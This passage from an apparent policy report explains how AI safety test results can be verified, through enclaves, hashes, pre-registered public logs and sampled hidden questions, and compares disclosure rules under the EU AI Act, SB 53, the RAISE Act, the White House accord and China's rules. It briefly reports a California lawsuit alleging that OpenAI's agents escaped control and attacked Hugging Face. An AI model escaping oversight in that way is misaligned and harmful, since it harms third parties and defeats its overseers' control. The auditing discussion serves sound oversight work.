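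Schnabl and colleagues suggest that developers could fine-tune models inside an enclave before an audit, but their prototype only compresses them. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes another way to link two versions of a model. The trainer publishes a record of commitments covering each training step, and verifiers challenge some of the steps. The method's fingerprints let a verifier connect a later version to an earlier one, which an ordinary hash doesn't do. *zkLLMPoT* can also include a second version of the model when a proof compares the two.

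If the hashes don't match in step 6, the developer may have trained the model further after the test, or someone may only have repackaged or compressed the file. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a failed hash check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating or a fault. The developer can avoid most false alarms by publishing the exact file it tested, along with the program that makes any smaller versions.

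### Hidden runs and the public log

Without the log entries in step 4, a developer could still cheat by making ten harmful copies, testing them all and disclosing only the one that scored 46%, even if another scored 58%. The hashes and signatures wouldn't expose this, because those for the disclosed run would all be genuine.

Even with a single copy, a developer that repeats the test often enough may get a passing score by luck.

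A public log makes runs harder to hide. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so nobody can remove or change an old entry without altering all the later ones. Outsiders keep copies and compare them, so they can catch an operator who shows different people different logs. Web browsers already rely on similar logs to expose fraudulent website certificates. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) uses such a log to record the approved model, marking scheme and prompts in advance, so that an agency can't change its rules later.

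The log helps only if the developer must register every run before it starts and report how it ended. Testing ten harmful copies then leaves ten entries, and readers can see if one has no result. Under the protocol for auditing AI research agents in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), every audit that starts also uses up part of an error budget fixed in advance, even if it crashes. A developer with a 5% budget and five planned runs could divide it equally. It would then need a test strict enough that a dangerous model had only a 1% chance of passing each run, and it couldn't add a sixth run.

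A developer could still run unregistered tests on its own machines. The biosecurity group can prevent this for its own questions by sending them only to enclaves that log each run. For tests the developer owns, a human reviewer would have to compare the log with the developer's computing records.

Developers can fairly object that tests often go wrong for innocent reasons. OpenAI had to correct its version of ProtocolQA and retest all the models, so the log would have shown abandoned runs. But it could have registered a new plan and explained the error, so that readers knew why the tests were repeated. Developers may also worry that competitors could learn from the log when a release was coming. They could post their commitments without naming the model and identify it at release.

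### Real results from bad tests

These tools can prove that a developer ran a test as stated, but not that the test was good. If OpenAI had run its first version of ProtocolQA in an enclave, the enclave would have signed the wrong scores. Meta could prove that it made every one of its 15-minute hacking attempts with Code World Model, but readers would still learn little about what an expert could achieve by fine-tuning the model.

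Secrecy makes a bad test harder to notice. *TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for private benchmarking, raised the question of how anyone can check the quality of questions that must stay hidden. The test's owner can partly solve this by committing to each question separately and letting an expert choose some at random to read. If 20 of 100 questions were useless, a sample of ten would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. The expert would still need to know enough about biology or hacking to recognise a useless question, and no proof can supply that knowledge.

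A signed score for GLM-5.3, which can build working attacks, would also help readers judge a private test of that skill. If the model scored close to zero, readers would know that the test was too weak to detect the skill.

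## What laws and voluntary agreements require developers to disclose

Most of the main AI laws require a developer to give a written account of the risks it examined and what it found, but they differ on who can read that account. None requires a developer to sign its scores on secure hardware or publicly commit to a pass mark. The table compares five sets of rules as of early December 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | White House accord | China's rules for public AI services |
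|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | In force since August 2023 |
| Open weights | Covered above a size limit | Covered above size limits | Covered above size limits | Covered if one of six signatories makes the model | Covered only when someone offers the model as a service |
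| Private tests | Required | Only those the developer's own framework calls for | As in California | Internal controls, but no set tests | Required, mainly on content |
| Who sees results | The regulator, and sometimes the public in summary | The public, in summary | The public, in summary | The company's board | The regulator |
| What can stay hidden | Trade secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets and security details, with an explanation | Similar to California | Everything | The results |
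| Outside review | Expected under a voluntary code, with exceptions | Optional | Optional | Promised | Optional |
| Breach | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Fine of up to $1 million | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No legal penalty | Warning, correction or suspension |

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in requiring tests for severe harm. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities rival those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale damage. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk. California's threshold is ten times higher (DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission can also classify a model below the EU threshold as having systemic risk.

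Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Offering a model's weights for download counts as putting it on the market, so these duties also apply to foreign companies that release open-weight models. The duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market then.

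The Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover these models. It frees developers from writing certain technical documents, including a record of test results for the regulator, but it no longer applies once a model has systemic risk. The licence must also qualify, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that restrict commercial use or set special terms for large users. The licences of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 set conditions for big companies, which would probably disqualify both models, whatever their size.

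A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese company was among the first signatories. Signatories with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's own policy covers almost the same areas. Signatories must also consider how they plan to release the model, and they must make its safeguards robust against attacks such as fine-tuning.

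By the time a model reaches the market, a signatory has to give the EU's AI Office a report justifying the release. Qualified outside evaluators must test the model unless the signatory can't find any, or can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The signatory has to publish only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

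The European Commission can fine a developer for breaking the EU AI Act's rules or for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It can also test a model and order the developer to withdraw it. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would be fully effective only if it came before the release, but the Act doesn't require developers to wait for the Commission's approval.

### California's SB 53

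California was the first US state to pass a law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training by the same developer, and has no exemption for open models. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which covers publishing its weights. Giving the model to outside evaluators doesn't count as deploying, so a developer can have it tested before the reporting duty begins.

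The main duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, uses outside assessors and reviews the results before a release. With every new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can include these summaries in a model card.

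SB 53 makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding but lets the company decide what to promise. It does not require specific tests or a minimum testing effort. Violations of a vague framework are harder to detect than violations of a precise pass mark, so the law could discourage developers from making the precise commitments that readers need. Developers must publish the summary before or at release, so the public may first see it when the weights are already online.

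The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It leaves out information that people can already find in similar form elsewhere, but only if the other source isn't an AI model. In this way, the definition is stricter than the comparisons many open-weight developers make. A developer can't exclude dangerous biology advice from its assessment just because a rival's open model gives the same advice.

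Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets a developer redact trade secrets and details that would harm public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. The developer must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. But the law requires only summaries, not whole test reports, so a developer can often leave out an awkward detail without redacting anything. In those cases, the redaction rules don't help readers.

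#### False statements about tests

California law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, so a developer can be punished for a false statement about its tests. If a developer ran a biology test three times and published only the one score below its threshold, the state could argue that this misled readers about the risk. The developer would not be liable if it had acted in good faith and its statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

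Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, only California's Attorney General can sue for a fine, and only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. Frontier developers with less revenue are also forbidden to mislead the public, but face no fine under this section. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while amending the bill. For a company that just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. That fine alone is unlikely to stop a profitable release, although a public lawsuit could cost the company much more.

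The state also has to find out about the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on news reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The law protects employees responsible for critical safety risks if they report a violation, so someone in that role who saw the two missing biology scores could come forward. But according to the Assembly's analysis, legislators removed contractors from this protection, which leaves out many of the outside specialists who see private tests.

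California has also used older laws, suing OpenAI in November 2026 under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws over an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The case concerns internal testing, and the allegations are unproven. If the state wins, developers will have more reason to be careful about how they describe their tests.

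### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. Both laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law relies on disclosure instead, so a developer that accurately reports a serious danger may still be free to publish the weights.

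The RAISE Act is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that don't pose an imminent danger to life. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee developers. Developers that make false statements can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

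Congress could override both state laws. The White House has proposed replacing state AI rules with a national standard, but a July copy of AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists the plan as not enacted.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

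1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Donald Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

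The agreement originally had no timetable, but on 3 December the White House announced dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December requirement to hire one just by signing a contract.

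The accord also doesn't say who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave the term undefined. Anthropic and OpenAI might count the evaluators who already work in their offices as independent.

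The accord's main weakness for open weights is that it concentrates on controls inside the company. An auditor could confirm that Meta monitors its own models well and never examine what a criminal could do with a fine-tuned copy of Muse Spark Open. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its test results or get the auditor's agreement before releasing weights.

The accord covers some developers that have published weights, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, but not most of the important open-weight developers. Those left out include DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent in China, Mistral in France, and Thinking Machines Lab in the United States.

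### What China asks of its developers

Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international agreement, in May 2024. Its signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below them. They also promised to be open with the public, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. In December 2024, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that made separate domestic promises, including one to test models for safety. Neither agreement has penalties.

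China's main binding rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. It is unclear whether a company that only posts weights online is offering a service. DeepSeek must follow the rules for its chatbot, and so must any other company that offers the public a service built on DeepSeek's weights.

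The Chinese requirements set unusually specific pass marks. A 2024 technical document, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, required providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse.

American and European readers rarely get such a clear threshold, but the Chinese tests mostly cover political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial violations. A model could pass them and still be very good at building cyberattacks. The authorities publish lists of registered services but not their test results. A government-backed governance framework from September 2025 discusses weapons, loss of control and the misuse of open models, but is only guidance. For the dangers that matter most in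 a weight release, Chinese developers therefore depend largely on their own policies, such as the one DeepSeek posted and removed in December.

California's SB 53 might apply to foreign developers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* notes that nothing in the law limits it to companies based in the state, and predicts that California will enforce it against any company that sells AI products there. The model would still have to exceed the law's threshold for training compute, and California could have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no American office.

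### Telling a regulator or telling the public

A regulator, like an outside reviewer, can see material that would be dangerous to publish, and EU rules let the AI Office request much of it. But officials can be slow or subject to political pressure, and what they learn may not reach the public in time, as happened with CAISI's results for DeepSeek's R1.

A June 2026 executive order also encourages developers to give the federal government and some operators of critical infrastructure private access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. Thirty days should be enough for a useful test, since British and American testers assessed Kimi K3's hacking skills in a week. But the framework for these reviews was confidential, and in September Americans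 for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Trump to publish it so the public could see how the government was examining the models.

SB 53 requires developers to disclose information to both the public and the state. The public gets the summary that comes with a release. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. If a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to publish but keeps using it, the state should learn something about the danger, but the public may never hear of it. Secrecy is easier to justify in that case than for a model whose weights are public.

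### The burden on small developers

Requirements that are the same for every developer cost small developers more in proportion to their size. An outside biology assessment takes about the same work whether the developer has 50 employees or 50,000. A company that gives its weights away may also earn nothing from most of the people who use them. If the rules were too expensive, universities and start-ups might stop publishing models, and the largest companies would face less competition. Desai also warns against audits so costly that smaller firms can't take part, and wants requirements to match the risk.

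California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so SB 53 includes computing and revenue limits. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model isn't a frontier developer under the law unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and doesn't have to report any risk tests.

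The limits also exclude some of the most influential open-weight models. A common estimate of training computing is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. DeepSeek's R1 builds on a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a third of the EU's limit and 3% of California's. R1's later training added some computing, but probably not enough to exceed either limit. OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia's H100 chips for gpt-oss-120b. Even at the chips' full rated speed for standard 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 7.5 × 10^24 operations, also below both limits. OpenAI ran its malicious fine-tuning tests on this model even though neither law would normally have required it to assess the model.

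The amount of computing used in training is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and GLM-5.3 became much better at building attacks without a new base model. Revenue is an even poorer guide for open weights, because anyone can download an open model, even one from a small company.

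In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes a yearly review of the definitions and size limits, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider the views of the open-source community and whether outsiders can check that a model is covered. It can only recommend changes, so the current limits will stay until the legislature changes them.
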